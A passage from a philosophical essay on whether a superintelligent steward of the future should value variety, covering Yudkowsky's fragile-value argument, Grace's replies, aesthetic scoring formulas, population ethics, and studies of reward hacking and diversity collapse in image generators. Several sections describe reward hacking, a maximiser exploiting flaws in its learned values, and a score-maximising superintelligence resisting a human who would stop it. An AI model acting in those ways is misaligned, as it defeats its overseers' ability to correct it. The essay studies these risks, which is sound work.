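Yudkowsky made his best-known version of the argument in *Value is Fragile* (2009). He claimed that a future would contain almost nothing of worth unless it inherited human values in detail. He imagined a mind that had almost all of them but lacked boredom. It would replay a single highly optimised experience until the end of time, everywhere it could reach. A mind that cared about the feelings of discovery and friendship, but not about whether they were true, would become its own experience machine. A mind that placed no value on conscious experience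 might make real discoveries with nobody there to enjoy them.

Yudkowsky argued that trying new things is useful to any agent that still has something to learn, but that only some agents want novelty for its own sake. A superintelligence might therefore not find endless repetition pointless, though many people expect that it would. *Curiosity Isn't Convergent*, an online supplement to the book he published with Nate Soares in 2025, illustrates this with a superintelligence that wants only to eat tasty cheesecake. It has a billion galaxies and cannot work out the best recipe in advance, so it spends a million years and one galaxy trying every plausible kind. When further improvements become negligible, it turns all the other galaxies into the best cheesecake it has found and eats that for ever. It knows that a human would be bored, but this gives it no reason to stop.

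Such an agent would search for a very long time. With 20 billion galaxies to fill, experimenting in one more uses up at most one galaxy's worth of cheesecake, so the experiment is worthwhile if it is expected to improve the recipe by more than about one part in 20 billion. Anyone who watched the early stages might conclude that variety was the machine's goal, and would see the mistake only when it stopped experimenting.

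Yudkowsky and Soares reject the similar hope that an AI would come to love beauty because a sense of beauty helps mathematicians make discoveries. They argue that a machine could do the same work by estimating which ideas are likely to be useful. They accept that language models may come to value some useful habits for their own sake, as people did, but see no reason to expect those values to match ours.

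A hedonist can accept all of this about machines and still think the replayed moment has value. If it is pleasant enough, it is close to what she wanted. Yudkowsky's example appeals to people who already value novelty, but it gives her no argument for valuing it.

Human boredom, on its own, wouldn't give the cosmos much variety either, because people get bored with repetition within their own lives. A steward could design one long, eventful and constantly surprising life and run it a trillion times, and nobody living it would ever be bored. Objecting to that future requires caring about variety between lives, as the Saturation View does.

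The economist Robin Hanson replied to Yudkowsky and Soares in *If Anything Changes, All Value Dies?* (2025). He suspects that they treat changes in the values of non-AI descendants as minor or unimportant. If value is as fragile as they think, such changes could matter greatly. A human civilisation might gradually edit out boredom because it is unpleasant, and end up replaying the same moment without any machine taking over.

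### How easily boredom could go missing

Katja Grace, who researches the long-term effects of AI, questioned whether value is so easy to lose. In *But exactly how complex and fragile* (2019), she wrote that she was "not yet convinced" that avoiding a repetitive or unconscious universe is "world-destroyingly hard". In the usual examples, somebody tries to write down what is good and forgets to include boredom, much as somebody describing a face might forget the nostrils. A machine that learns from pictures of faces rarely leaves out the nostrils, and Grace expected that a machine could similarly learn what human flourishing looks like. She thought even a written description might come close if a hundred people worked on it for a hundred years.

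She also doubted that early mistakes would be permanent. If AI gradually becomes a large part of the world's systems, people can keep correcting it, and the outcome depends on whether they correct it faster than its influence grows. Laws and social pressure already correct companies and individuals in a similar way when their aims conflict with everyone else's. She agreed that imperfect values would be a big problem if an AI suddenly took over the world, though they might not destroy all value. Three years later, in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, she still listed reasons to doubt that value is fragile.

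Part of the disagreement is about the difference between leaving a value out and giving it the wrong weight. Leaving it out can be far worse, as an invented example shows. A steward has to divide its matter among 1,001 kinds of experience, one of quality 100 and the rest of quality 50. The true value of each kind is its quality multiplied by the square root of its share of the matter (the share to the power 0.5), so more of the same kind adds less and less value. A steward that underrates variety might use the power 0.9 instead. One that ignores variety uses the power 1 and puts all its matter into the best kind.

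| Power the steward uses | Share given to the best kind | True value achieved | Percentage of the maximum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 (correct) | 0.4% | 1,584 | 100% |
| 0.9 | 51% | 1,183 | 75% |
| 1 | 100% | 100 | 6% |

The steward that badly underrates variety still achieves three-quarters of the possible value. This fits Grace's suggestion that learned but imperfect values might produce a wondrous utopia, though not the best one. The last row fits Yudkowsky's warning about a missing value.

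Grace seems right that nobody is now likely to leave boredom out by accident. Boredom appears throughout human writing, and any current language model can explain why an eternity of one moment would be dull. But a machine can understand boredom without caring about it, as the cheesecake eater does. Besides warning that programmers might forget boredom, Yudkowsky denied that machines would come to share our values simply by being intelligent.

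A commenter on Grace's post raised the harder problem that a maximiser would look for errors in its learned picture of morality and exploit them. In the table, every steward has a correct list of the 1,001 kinds. Suppose instead that a steward uses the right power but counts a thousand shades of background blue as a thousand kinds of experience. It could then produce the best experience in a thousand shades and give itself a very high score, when the true value would be only 100. Avoiding this requires something like the judgement people use when they are bored by a thousand table legs but not by a thousand breaths.

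### Interest and purpose in a solved world

Bostrom's *Letter from Utopia* (2008) describes what a good future would be like for the people in it. A possible future self writes to the reader, asking for help in coming to exist, and urges people to overcome death, enlarge their minds and raise their wellbeing. This self explains that words such as "happy" describe human feelings and come nowhere near describing its own. The letter eloquently promotes the experience version, but gives little idea of what a utopian would do all day.

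*Deep Utopia* (2024) takes up that question in the form of a week of university lectures. Bostrom supposes that everything has gone well and that machines can do every job better than people. Paid work would disappear, and so would the reasons for much of what people do in their free time. Nobody would need to exercise if a pill kept them fit, or to study if a machine could put knowledge directly into their brains.

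The same technology could easily switch off the feeling of boredom, so Bostrom distinguishes feeling bored from having a life that really is boring. Egan's carver, for example, is fascinated by a life that most people would call very dull.

Real interest could also run out. Bostrom suggests that few discoveries in adult life are as momentous as an infant's discovery that there is a world outside her and that objects still exist when she can't see them. By that standard, the most interesting part of people's lives is over before they can talk. An immortal could keep making discoveries that momentous only by repeatedly becoming a larger kind of mind. A steward would also have to decide at what scale to look for interest. A first love affair is a great event in one person's life, but it adds almost nothing new to a galaxy where the same thing has happened a trillion times. If only novelty at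 the scale of the galaxy counted, the steward would have little reason to let anyone fall in love again.

Bostrom offers five ways to fill a life in such a world. Utopians could feel enormous pleasure. They could take that pleasure in worthwhile things, such as beauty and truth, which would make their experience rich as well as pleasant. They could also do things for their own sake, adopt artificial purposes, and take part in traditions and relationships that need them in particular. Golf already provides an artificial purpose. A golfer wants to get the ball into the hole by hitting it with a club, so a robot that dropped it in would be no help. Similarly, if your friend wants a song written by you, a better song by a machine will not do.

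He also expects fainter values to become easier to notice once people have met their urgent needs, as stars do after sunset. Spending a hospital's drug budget on beautiful corridors would be callous, but that objection doesn't apply where nobody is ill. This gives beauty a larger place in the future than it has now. It does not support premise 3, because beauty gains importance here when the other goods are secure, and a steward that sacrificed them for more beauty would bring the urgent needs back.

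### The psychologically rich life

Psychologists have asked how many people would choose an interesting life over a happy one. *A Psychologically Rich Life* (2022), by Shigehiro Oishi and Erin Westgate, describes a rich life as one with varied, interesting experiences that change how a person sees things. It contrasts this with a happy life, which is pleasant, comfortable and stable, and a meaningful life, which has purpose and makes a difference to others.

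Researchers measure richness with a questionnaire in which people rate how much they agree with 17 statements, for example that they have had many new experiences or that their life would make a good novel or film. The scores overlap with those for happiness and meaning, but people with rich lives tend to be especially open to new experience, and they report strong negative emotions as well as strong positive ones. Students who spent a term abroad came back with higher scores for richness, but not for happiness or meaning.

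An earlier study by Oishi and colleagues, *Happiness, Meaning, and Psychological Richness* (2020), asked people in nine countries, including India, Angola, Japan, Germany and the United States, which of the three lives they would choose if they could have only one. Depending on the country, about 50 to 70 per cent chose the happy life, 14 to 39 per cent the meaningful one, and 7 to 17 per cent the rich one.

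The same researchers asked 1,611 Americans and 680 Koreans what they most regretted and how undoing it would have changed their lives. About 28 per cent of the Americans and 35 per cent of the Koreans thought their lives would have been psychologically richer. Those shares are larger than the shares who chose a psychologically rich life as their ideal, perhaps because people can regret a missed adventure without giving up any happiness for it.

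The low figures for the rich life therefore don't show that most people care little about richness. A forced choice shows what someone puts first, but not how much of it they would trade for something else. A person who picks happiness might still accept slightly less of it to avoid living the same day over and over. The happy life in the survey is also an ordinary human one, with friends, seasons and changes of job, so people who chose it weren't choosing uniform bliss.

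People were also choosing only for themselves. Someone who wants a quiet life in a village can be glad that other people cross deserts and write operas. If a steward gave everybody the life they preferred, the result would be a mixture of all three kinds. One person's choice to accept hardship for the sake of an interesting life does not entitle a steward to create other people who will suffer in order to be interesting.

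Choices about an eighty-year human life may also be a poor guide to what anyone would want after a million years. And a steward that designs new minds would decide what they want. If it made only minds that prefer comfort, a later survey would find almost unanimous support for comfort, but this would not be evidence that the steward had chosen well.

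## Scoring beauty so that a machine can pursue it

A maximiser needs a score for every option it could choose, including things nobody has seen or heard, so a survey of what people like is not enough. G. E. Moore denied that there could be a single criterion of beauty, but mathematicians and computer scientists have proposed several, and engineers have recently trained image generators to score highly on one of them.

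### Order divided by complexity

In 1933 the American mathematician George David Birkhoff defined aesthetic value as *M* = *O*/*C*, a thing's order divided by its complexity. *Echoes of the Land* (2025), a paper about an art installation that models earthquakes, explains that under this formula, order increases beauty and complexity reduces it.

To apply the formula, someone has to decide what to count. One simple choice for flat shapes is to count symmetries as order and sides as complexity. A square has eight symmetries, four rotations (including the one that leaves it where it was) and four reflections, so it scores 8/4 = 2. A lopsided quadrilateral scores 1/4. A regular hexagon has twelve symmetries and six sides, so it also scores 2. A circle has infinitely many symmetries and a single edge, so it scores higher than every polygon. Birkhoff used a more elaborate count, which put the square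 first among the ninety polygons he ranked.

Dividing by complexity favours patterns with hardly anything in them, including in music. *An Order-Complexity Model for Aesthetic Quality Assessment of Symbolic Homophony Music Scores* (2023) divides harmony and symmetry by entropy, which is roughly how unpredictable the notes are, and Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that would print the piece. If all the terms have positive weights, one note repeated for an hour should score very well, because it is perfectly symmetrical and has almost no entropy or complexity.

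*Echoes of the Land* reports that later experiments on Birkhoff's ratio gave contradictory results. In *Aesthetic complexity*, the physicist Karl Svozil instead places appeal in a range between monotony and chaos, much as Hartshorne's diagram did. He thinks natural forms fix this range for humans and that it can shift only a little. If so, a machine could learn roughly where the range lies for us, but that wouldn't help a steward decide which range to give the new minds it designs.

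### Beauty as compression

In *Driven by Compression Progress* (2008), the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber argued that a pattern is beautiful to someone if she can describe it briefly, given what she already knows. Someone who has seen many faces can store a typical face and describe each new one by how it differs, so a face close to the typical one takes few bits to describe. Schmidhuber thinks this explains why many people prefer faces like their own, which they see in the mirror every day.

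He distinguishes beauty from interest, which depends on how fast the description is getting shorter. For example, take a grid of 1,000 squares, each black or white. At first, an observer needs 1,000 bits to describe it, one for each square. She then notices that the right half mirrors the left, so she can describe one half in 500 bits and state the rule in another 50. Later she spots a motif that recurs within that half, which saves another 150 bits. The rest is random, so the description stays at 400 bits however long she looks.

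| Stage | Length of description (bits) | Bits saved since the last stage |
|---|---|---|
| First sight | 1,000 | none |
| She notices the mirror symmetry | 550 | 450 |
| She spots the motif | 400 | 150 |
| She keeps looking | 400 | 0 |

The grid grows more beautiful to her until the description shrinks to 400 bits, and then its beauty stays the same. It interests her only while the description is shrinking. Schmidhuber (2007) wrote that "known beauty is boring" in an earlier paper, *Simple Algorithmic Principles of Discovery, Subjective Beauty, Selective Attention, Curiosity & Creativity*.

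A machine that maximised compressibility would choose a blank page over the grid, because "all white" takes perhaps 20 bits to describe. It could score equally well by sitting in the dark. Schmidhuber avoids this by ranking only patterns the observer regards as comparable, such as two faces or two proofs of a theorem. That restriction is sensible in a theory of human taste, but it gives a steward no way to compare faces with proofs, or either with empty space, as a steward must.

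Schmidhuber would have machines maximise progress instead. An agent in a dark room makes no progress, because its experience is already as compressible as it can be. An agent watching white noise makes none either, because noise never becomes compressible. The grid is better than both, but it can provide only 600 bits of progress, and only once, so the agent has to keep finding new patterns to make more.

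This sounds closer to what supporters of the variety version want. Schmidhuber thinks the same drive motivates infants, mathematicians, composers and comedians, and perhaps it does. But it would have odd consequences as the final goal of a superintelligence. Someone who already knew both regularities would start at 400 bits and save nothing, so the superintelligence could raise its score by creating ignorant minds. It could also have one machine hide simple codes in long strings of digits and another break them. And unless forgetting lowers the score as much as learning raises it, an agent could wipe its memory every evening and enjoy the same grid again every morning.

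The score also leaves out much of what people value in beauty. Schmidhuber sets aside a song that someone loves because it reminds her of her first kiss, since that pleasure doesn't come from learning. The learning also counts even if nobody enjoys it. He thinks consciousness arises when a compressor forms an internal symbol for itself, which it needs to describe its own history efficiently. Anyone who doubts that such a symbol is enough for consciousness will worry that a universe of compression progress might contain no experience.

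### Symmetry in the experience itself

In *Principia Qualia* (2016), Michael Edward Johnson looked for the score in experience itself. He supposed that every conscious experience has a corresponding mathematical object that captures all its qualities and how they are related. His symmetry theory of valence (how good or bad an experience feels) holds that the more symmetrical this object is, the more pleasant the experience is. Johnson later co-founded the Qualia Research Institute, which has developed the theory further.

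The theory is about the symmetry of the experience itself, so it doesn't predict that people will enjoy looking at symmetrical objects. Its supporters point to the pleasantness of consonant chords, whose frequencies stand in simple ratios, and to blissful states in meditation that people describe as smooth or uniform. This evidence is suggestive but weak. A direct test would require deriving the mathematical object from measurements of a brain, and there is no accepted method for doing that. The institute proposed measuring the consonance between patterns of brain activity instead, but if that measure failed to track pleasure, the measure could be wrong rather than the theory.

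Brain activity is also highly synchronised in many epileptic seizures, yet people usually report no bliss afterwards. A defender of the theory can fairly reply that they were often unconscious, so there was no experience to be symmetrical. But if defenders can reply this way, the theory is hard to refute without an independent way to detect experience.

If the theory is true, the best experience is presumably as uniform as possible. Whitehead, who wanted contrast as well as harmony, would have found it rather limited. The theory scores pleasantness but not richness, so a steward that relied on it would again aim for Pearce's uniform bliss.

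### Training image generators on a score

Engineers score beauty by asking people what they like and fitting a formula to the answers. Black, Janner and colleagues (2023), in *Training Diffusion Models with Reinforcement Learning*, used a scorer that the non-profit LAION had released the year before. Its makers fitted it to 176,000 human ratings of images on a scale from 1 to 10. The top-rated images were mostly artworks.

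The scorer relies on CLIP, a neural network that turns any picture into a list of numbers called an embedding. The scorer multiplies each number by a fixed weight and adds up the results. *Reward Tilting via Semantic Noising* (2026) describes it as a linear projection of the normalised embedding, where "normalised" means that every embedding is scaled to the same length. If there were only two numbers, with weights 3 and 4, the embedding (1, 0) would score 3 and (0, 1) would score 4. The embedding (0.6, 0.8) would score 5, and no other embedding of that length could match it. The real scorer uses many more numbers, but it also has only one best embedding. Many pictures may have embeddings close to that one, but a machine maximising the score has no reason to make more than one of them.

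A diffusion model makes a picture by starting with random noise and removing it in steps. Black and colleagues treated each step as a move in a game whose only reward is the score of the finished picture. They adjusted the model to make high-scoring sequences of moves more likely. The score can stand for beauty, but they also used the same method to train some models to produce pictures with the smallest possible files and others to produce pictures with the largest.

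In *Diffusion Alignment as Variational Expectation-Maximization*, Lee, Kim and colleagues (2025) compared several ways of raising the LAION score. They used an older image model, Stable Diffusion 1.5, and forty simple prompts about animals. In the table below, diversity is the average visual difference between pictures. ImageReward estimates how much people would like a picture as a response to its prompt, so it tends to fall when the picture stops matching the prompt.

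| Method | Aesthetic score | Diversity | ImageReward |
|---|---|---|---|
| No aesthetic training | 5.40 | 0.65 | 0.90 |
| DDPO, the method of Black and colleagues | 6.83 | 0.48 | 0.27 |
| TDPO | 6.78 | 0.39 | 0.51 |
| DRaFT | 7.22 | 0.46 | 0.19 |
| DAV, the method of Lee and colleagues | 8.04 | 0.53 | 0.95 |
| DAV with a penalty for drifting from the original model | 6.99 | 0.58 | 1.13 |
| DAS, which searches for better pictures without retraining | 7.22 | 0.65 | 1.07 |

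Every retrained model lost diversity. The losses ranged from 11 per cent for the cautious version of DAV to 40 per cent for TDPO, although TDPO's designers had built it to prevent over-optimisation. The three older methods also lost fidelity on average, but the results for DDPO and DRaFT varied so much between runs that the size of the loss is uncertain. The figures for those two methods also understate the losses, because Lee and colleagues took them from the last point before the models collapsed.

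*Diffusion Fine-Tuning via Reparameterized Policy Gradient of the Soft Q-Function* (2025) calls the two failures semantic collapse, in which the content becomes unrecognisable, and diversity collapse. The image model in *Beyond VLM-Based Rewards* (2026), trained with a different reward, began late in training to add people nobody had asked for and to drift towards the style of animated films. *NormGuard* (2026) reports that rewards based on human preferences can also produce over-sharpened pictures with a colour bias and unnatural lighting.

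A scorer can miss faults that anyone would notice. Hong, Kao and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image Reinforcement Learning*, found that reward training produced duplicated limbs, warped tennis rackets and a human body merged with the head of a bear. They then collected 202 pairs of pictures, each with one that people had marked as sound and one marked as flawed. The LAION scorer gave the sound picture the higher score in only 84 pairs, fewer than expected by chance. The models they studied had trained on other rewards, so this shows only that the LAION score would have done little to prevent the flaws, not that it caused them.

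Hong and colleagues built another scorer to detect such flaws, and it chose correctly in 161 pairs. When they added it to a reward based on human preferences, the pictures' realism score on a separate test rose from 0.45 to 0.58, but their aesthetic score on that test fell from 0.61 to 0.55. The earlier pictures had been more striking partly because they were less realistic.

These failures can be avoided. The search method in the table raised the score by 1.82 points with no loss of diversity. *Gradient Preconditioning for Efficient and Reliable Reward-Guided Generation* (2026) reports a score of 8.9, again without retraining, and no decline on a second scorer not used in the optimisation. On 1,125 pictures, one measure of diversity was slightly higher than without optimisation and another slightly lower. Retraining changes the model that generates all the pictures, whereas these methods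 improve each picture from its own random starting point, which probably helps to keep the pictures different.

A steward could learn from this to improve many different designs a little rather than convert everything to the highest-scoring one. But it would first need varied designs. In *It's Never Too Late* (2026), Harrington, Koepke and colleagues found that current image models, even without aesthetic training, produce surprisingly little variety from a repeated prompt. The researchers could restore much of that variety by adjusting the initial noise.

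### Time is a river

Language models repeat themselves too. Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Hivemind*, gave 25 models 100 open-ended requests from real users, 50 times each, and measured how similar the answers were in meaning. In 79 per cent of cases, the average similarity between one model's answers to the same request was above 0.8. Answers from different models had average similarities between 0.71 and 0.82. Two models wrote the same motto for a self-help page. When the models were asked for a metaphor about time, most answers called it a river and a smaller group called it a weaver.

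Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, objected that 0.8 is a low threshold. Answers to one prompt share a topic and a format, so they look similar even when their ideas differ. Between 20 and 32 per cent of pairs with different ideas exceeded 0.8. The pairs in the original study exceeded it two to three times as often, so some sameness remains after this correction.

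They also repeated the time experiment with 15 newer models. The river appeared in 80.5 per cent of 750 answers, but time was also a sculptor, a pickpocket, a glacier and a calligrapher. Some of this variety came from answers that offered several metaphors. Among answers that chose one, the river's share was 85 per cent. Time drew some of the least varied answers of the twelve topics they tried, so these results overstate the general problem.

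Neither study collected answers from people, who might well say "river" most of the time too, so it is unclear how much less varied the models are than human writers. It is also unclear why the models converge. Jiang and colleagues mention shared training data as one possibility, so the repeated rivers don't prove that training on human preferences destroys variety. Schaeffer and colleagues found that changing the prompt reliably made the answers more diverse, so the models can produce other metaphors, though by default they mostly don't.

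### One score for many tastes

Jiang and colleagues also asked 25 people to judge each answer in a large set. The judges often disagreed, and where they did, AI systems' scores matched the human ratings less well. Part of the problem is what such systems are trained to predict. *VILA* (2023), a Google paper on judging photographs, notes that aesthetic models usually learn to predict the average opinion.

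An average is a good guide only if tastes are similar. Psychologists measure how similar they are by asking several people to rate the same things more than once, to separate stable personal preferences from passing moods. Johannes Hönekopp found in 2006 that shared and personal taste contribute about equally to judgements of faces. In *Private and Shared Taste in Art and Face Appreciation* (2016), Helmut Leder and colleagues found that personal taste accounted for 40 per cent of taste in faces and 75 per cent in abstract art. Edward Vessel and colleagues reported in 2018 that people agree more about faces and landscapes than about buildings and artworks.

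These percentages limit how well any single score can do. If personal taste accounts for 75 per cent of the stable differences in how much people like abstract paintings, even a perfect score for shared taste explains only the other 25 per cent. Its correlation with one person's preferences would be the square root of 0.25, or 0.5. For faces it would be the square root of 0.6, or about 0.77. A single score would therefore predict tolerably well which faces a stranger will find attractive, but it would be poor at predicting which abstract paintings she will like.

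Averaging can also favour things that nobody loves. Ada rates one painting 9 and Ben rates it 1, and they give a second painting the opposite ratings. Both rate a third painting 6. The third has the highest average, so a steward that used a single score would give each of them a copy of it. If the steward knew their separate tastes, it could give each of them the painting they rated 9. Respecting personal taste therefore produces some variety without assuming that variety is good in itself.

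### Tegmark's two requirements

The physicist Max Tegmark argued in *Friendly Artificial Intelligence* (2014) that a final goal for the universe must be both definable and desirable, and that no goal yet proposed seems to be both. A goal is definable, in his sense, if it still makes sense however much the AI learns. His example of a goal that fails this test is getting as many human souls as possible into heaven, which would stop making sense if the AI discovered that there are no souls. He also sees no guarantee that a superintelligence could rigorously define words such as "beautiful", because they come from our evolutionary history.

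Physics offers quantities that are likely to stay well defined, such as entropy or the computing capacity of the universe. Maximising entropy leads to heat death, a uniform state in which nothing changes. Tegmark also considers the total amount of consciousness, which some scientists hope to measure, but asks whether ten billion people in unbearable pain are better than nine billion happy ones. He concludes that a superintelligence could probably achieve a rigorously defined goal better if it got rid of us. Even Özkural (2014), who dismisses in *Godseed* the idea that a misprogrammed AI would destroy the world, accepts that seemingly benevolent goals may be risky.

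The candidates mostly support Tegmark's view. Birkhoff's ratio can be defined once somebody decides what to count, but maximising it would favour a universe of circles, which few people want. Compressibility can be defined for a given programming language, although Schmidhuber acknowledges that there is no general way to find the shortest program, and maximising it leads to a blank page. Compression progress can be defined only for a particular learner, and a steward could manipulate the score by choosing the learner.

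The LAION scorer is fully defined, since anyone can download its weights. But those weights summarise people's reactions to pictures they had seen. Tegmark points out that most possible arrangements of matter are strange cosmic scenes that humans have no experience of. The scorer would still score a picture of one, but there would be little reason to trust the result.

The symmetry theory is the most interesting exception. It is meant to measure how good an experience feels, which Tegmark found missing from the amount of consciousness. If the theory were true and precise, hedonists would have a goal that was both definable and, to them, desirable. Non-hedonists would still object, because whether a goal is desirable depends on who is judging it, and better physics wouldn't change that.

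Tegmark may also demand too much. He assumes that a truly well-defined goal would specify where every particle should be at the end of time, but a goal could instead be a ranking of whole histories, like the one Leibniz's God makes. People also pursue beauty competently without defining it. They recognise it well enough to choose between two garden designs, and a machine might learn to do the same, as Grace suggested about human flourishing in general.

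The image experiments suggest how a machine could use a score without maximising it. It could make sixteen pictures and keep the one that scores best, as *Reward Tilting via Semantic Noising* does for a baseline. It could check that picture against scorers that weren't used to choose it, and stop when they begin to disagree. Then a person could look at the result. All of this depends on someone who isn't trying to raise the score having the authority to stop the process, and a superintelligence whose only goal was a higher score would have a reason to prevent that.

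## Population theories that count variety

A steward that can score single pictures or experiences still needs a way to value a billion of them together. Population ethics studies this problem by comparing worlds that differ in who lives in them and how many people there are. The best-known theories add up or average people's welfare, so variety among the people doesn't itself affect the result. A few philosophers have proposed that each addition to a world can be worth less than the one before. More recently, some have made the size of that reduction depend on how closely the addition resembles what already exists.

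### When one more person adds less

The total view leads to what Derek Parfit called the Repugnant Conclusion. On this view, a world of a billion people with wonderful lives, each with a welfare of 100, is worse than a world of more than 100 trillion people whose lives are barely worth living, each with a welfare of 0.001.

Judging worlds by their average welfare avoids this but creates another problem. Sider (1991), in *Might Theory X Be a Theory of Diminishing Marginal Value?*, illustrates it with an example from Parfit. Adam and Eve each have a welfare of 100 and could create a hundred people with a welfare of 99 each. Doing so would lower the average to about 99.02, so the average view forbids it, although everyone would have an excellent life.

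In *Value and population size*, Hurka (1983) argued that extra people add more value to a small population than to a large one. According to Sider, he supported this with an analogy to endangered species, whose last few members people go to great lengths to save simply because there are so few. His theory is a compromise in which the value of a small world is close to its total welfare, while the value of a large world depends almost entirely on the average.

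James Hudson objected in *The diminishing marginal value of happy people* (1987) that the compromise has the faults of the theories it combines. Suppose someone creates a hermit who will have a pleasant life and never meet anyone. The hermit may lower the average enough to make the world worse if the ancient Egyptians lived very well, but he raises the average if they were miserable. Whether it is right to create him would then depend on how well the ancient Egyptians lived, which seems absurd.

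Sider showed that a compromise theory can escape this example. His theory ranks happy people from best off to worst off and divides each person's welfare in turn by 1, *r*, *r*² and so on, where *r* is greater than 1. If *r* is 1.01, the hundredth person's welfare counts for about 37 per cent of its full amount, and people with a welfare of 100 can't be worth more than 10,100 together, however many there are. Adding a happy person always makes the world better, whatever happened in Egypt. But the theory gives most weight to the people who are best off, and Sider didn't recommend it.

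None of these theories counts variety. On Hurka's view, the millionth person adds little value even if she is unlike anyone who has ever lived, and a thousand copies of one happy woman are worth as much as a thousand equally happy strangers.

### Copied colonies

Livermore counts kinds of experience as well as people. He imagines a society that plans to settle other solar systems with large ships, each home to about a million people. The ships will carry frozen embryos, and robots will raise the first generation. Under the Identical Plan, the society splits one set of a million embryos into many sets of identical twins, so every ship starts with the same population. Under the Unique Plan, every ship starts with a different one. The Identical Plan is easier and produces many more colonies.

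There are practical reasons to prefer the Unique Plan. A varied set of colonies is more likely to include some that survive an unexpected danger, and colonists might find their projects less worthwhile if they knew that near-copies of themselves were doing the same things elsewhere. Livermore removes both reasons by stipulating that the Identical Plan produces more welfare even after allowing for the risk, and that the colonists don't mind being copies. He still thinks the Unique Plan is better in one respect, because it contains more varied experience.

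Livermore calls this view *heteric welfarism*, from the Greek for "different". It counts diversity of experience as a good alongside total welfare and equality, and he defends it by comparing diversity with equality. An egalitarian may object to an unequal society even if nobody in it minds, and Livermore likewise objects to repetition that bothers none of the colonists. The comparison will persuade only people who think a pattern can matter even when it makes nobody worse off, but many people think this about equality.

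Livermore suggests measuring diversity with an index devised by the economist Martin Weitzman. It uses the distance between each pair of members of a group, and the distance is small if the two are alike. As Livermore describes the method, you start with any member, find the one nearest to it and write down the distance. Then you find the member nearest to either of those two, write down that distance, and continue until nobody is left. The sum of the distances is the group's diversity.

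Suppose two American undergraduates have experiences 1 unit apart, a Sumerian farmer is 10 units from each of them, and an octopus is 100 units from all three. The diversity of the group is 1 + 10 + 100 = 111. A third undergraduate, 1 unit from the other two, raises it to 112. An exact copy of someone already in the group adds nothing. In a simple count of kinds, the octopus and the third undergraduate would add the same amount.

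The index also applies to the colonies. Suppose the society can build 1,000 identical colonies or 600 unique ones, each colony has a welfare of 1, and any two unique colonies are 1 unit apart. The identical colonies have a diversity of 0 and the unique ones 599. If each unit of diversity is worth *w* units of welfare, the plans are worth 1,000 and 600 + 599*w*, so the Unique Plan is better if *w* is more than about 0.67. Livermore does not specify *w*, and a steward could not choose between the plans without it.

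A steward could also exploit the index. If experiences differ only in the shade of blue in the background, adding intermediate shades doesn't raise the score, because the gaps between neighbouring shades can't add up to more than the distance between the lightest and the darkest. But if the shades differ in both hue and brightness, each over a range of 1 unit, a square grid of 10 by 10 shades scores 11, and a grid of 100 by 100 scores 101. The steward could raise the score as high as it liked by making the grid finer, without making anything that people would call new.

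Livermore also asks whether to measure the variety of lives or of single experiences. In his example, three people have three experiences each, and every experience is of kind X, Y or Z.

| World | Abe | Betty | Caleb |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left World | X, Y, Z | X, Y, Y | X, Z, Z |
| Right World | X, Y, Z | X, Y, Z | X, Y, Z |

Each kind of experience occurs three times in both worlds, so the worlds are equally diverse if we count experiences. If we count lives, Right World has no diversity, although each person in it has a more varied life than Betty or Caleb has in Left World. Livermore leans towards counting lives, because it is hard to say where one experience ends and the next begins.

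That choice affects how a society treats people. If a scarce medicine could save either some members of a small, unusual culture or the same number from a large, uniform one, variety is a reason to save those from the small culture. Livermore thinks that equal respect may override this reason when lives are at stake, but that variety is a stronger reason in decisions about who comes into existence, such as how to allocate fertility treatment. A steward filling an empty galaxy would mostly face decisions about who comes into existence.

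### The capsule, the box and the genie

Baum and Owe tested their intuitions about diversity of all kinds, including diversity among things that have no experiences. In their first thought experiment, the universe is about to be destroyed and people can save three household objects in an indestructible capsule. Baum and Owe would save a cup, a ball and a shoe rather than three cups, even though nobody will ever see them.

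They noticed that they might value these objects as relics of humanity, so they replaced them with a blargh, a criftula and a dombit, which we know only to be different from one another. They also had a random process fill the capsule, so that nobody chose its contents. They still hoped for one of each. This is a cleaner test than Moore's two worlds because we have nothing pretty to picture. But they give up nothing by preferring the mixed capsule, so the test can show only that diversity has some value for them, not how much.

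Their second experiment is a box that makes its contents as diverse as possible and changes nothing else. They were somewhat drawn to a happy medium, as in Hartshorne's diagram, where a thing can be too complex to be beautiful. But they suspected this came from the limits of human minds and from the practical harm that too much diversity does to real ecosystems, and they tentatively concluded that more diversity is better.

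Baum and Owe were less sure what the box should produce. One common definition of diversity combines the number of categories, how evenly things are spread among them, and how different the categories are. A hundred objects of a hundred different kinds score highly on this definition, but having exactly one of each makes the overall pattern monotonous. Baum and Owe would prefer 80 to 90 kinds in unequal numbers, though they admit they didn't derive this range from anything.

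The last experiment is closest to the proposal. A genie offers to rearrange the entire cosmos in whatever way is morally best. If the most valuable arrangement of matter is a single pattern repeated everywhere, the genie can add variety only by giving up some other good, such as wellbeing. One of the two authors would give up none and use diversity only to break ties, while the other would give up a little. In the example of two galaxies, where repeated experiences are worth 100 and varied ones average 99, the first author has to choose the repeated experiences. The second might accept a one per cent loss, but perhaps not twenty.

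Baum and Owe therefore think that diversity has intrinsic value but may be weak compared with other goods. They stress that this is uncertain, and it rests on the intuitions of two people who disagree. Still, it is notable that they gave variety so little weight when it meant giving up other goods, because they were willing to grant that a cup, a ball and a shoe have value in an empty universe.

### Why most theories prefer copies

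William MacAskill gives variety far more weight in Forethought's April 2026 draft, which came out of his work with the philosopher Christian Tarsney. He compares two worlds with the same enormous population. In Variety, everybody has a very good life, the best lives are only modestly better than the worst, and hardly any two people are alike. In Homogeneity, everybody is an exact copy of the happiest person in Variety and lives exactly the same life as her. MacAskill thinks Variety is better.

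Nearly all existing theories imply the opposite, which he proves from two principles that most of them share. Under Pareto, if two worlds contain the same people, and some are better off in one of them and nobody is worse off, that world is better. Under Anonymity, two worlds are equally good if they have the same number of people at each level of welfare. The proof works as well with three people as with trillions.

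| World | Who lives in it | Welfare |
|---|---|---|
| Variety | three different people | 98, 99, 100 |
| Improved Variety | the same three people | 100, 100, 100 |
| Homogeneity | three copies of the happiest person | 100, 100, 100 |

Pareto implies that Improved Variety is better than Variety, and Anonymity implies that Improved Variety and Homogeneity are equally good. Homogeneity is therefore better than Variety, and anyone who disagrees has to reject one of the principles. MacAskill restricts both principles to worlds that contain the same kinds of life, though he only needs to restrict Anonymity in this example. The three people in Improved Variety still differ from one another, so he can say that Improved Variety is better than Homogeneity even though the welfare levels are the same.

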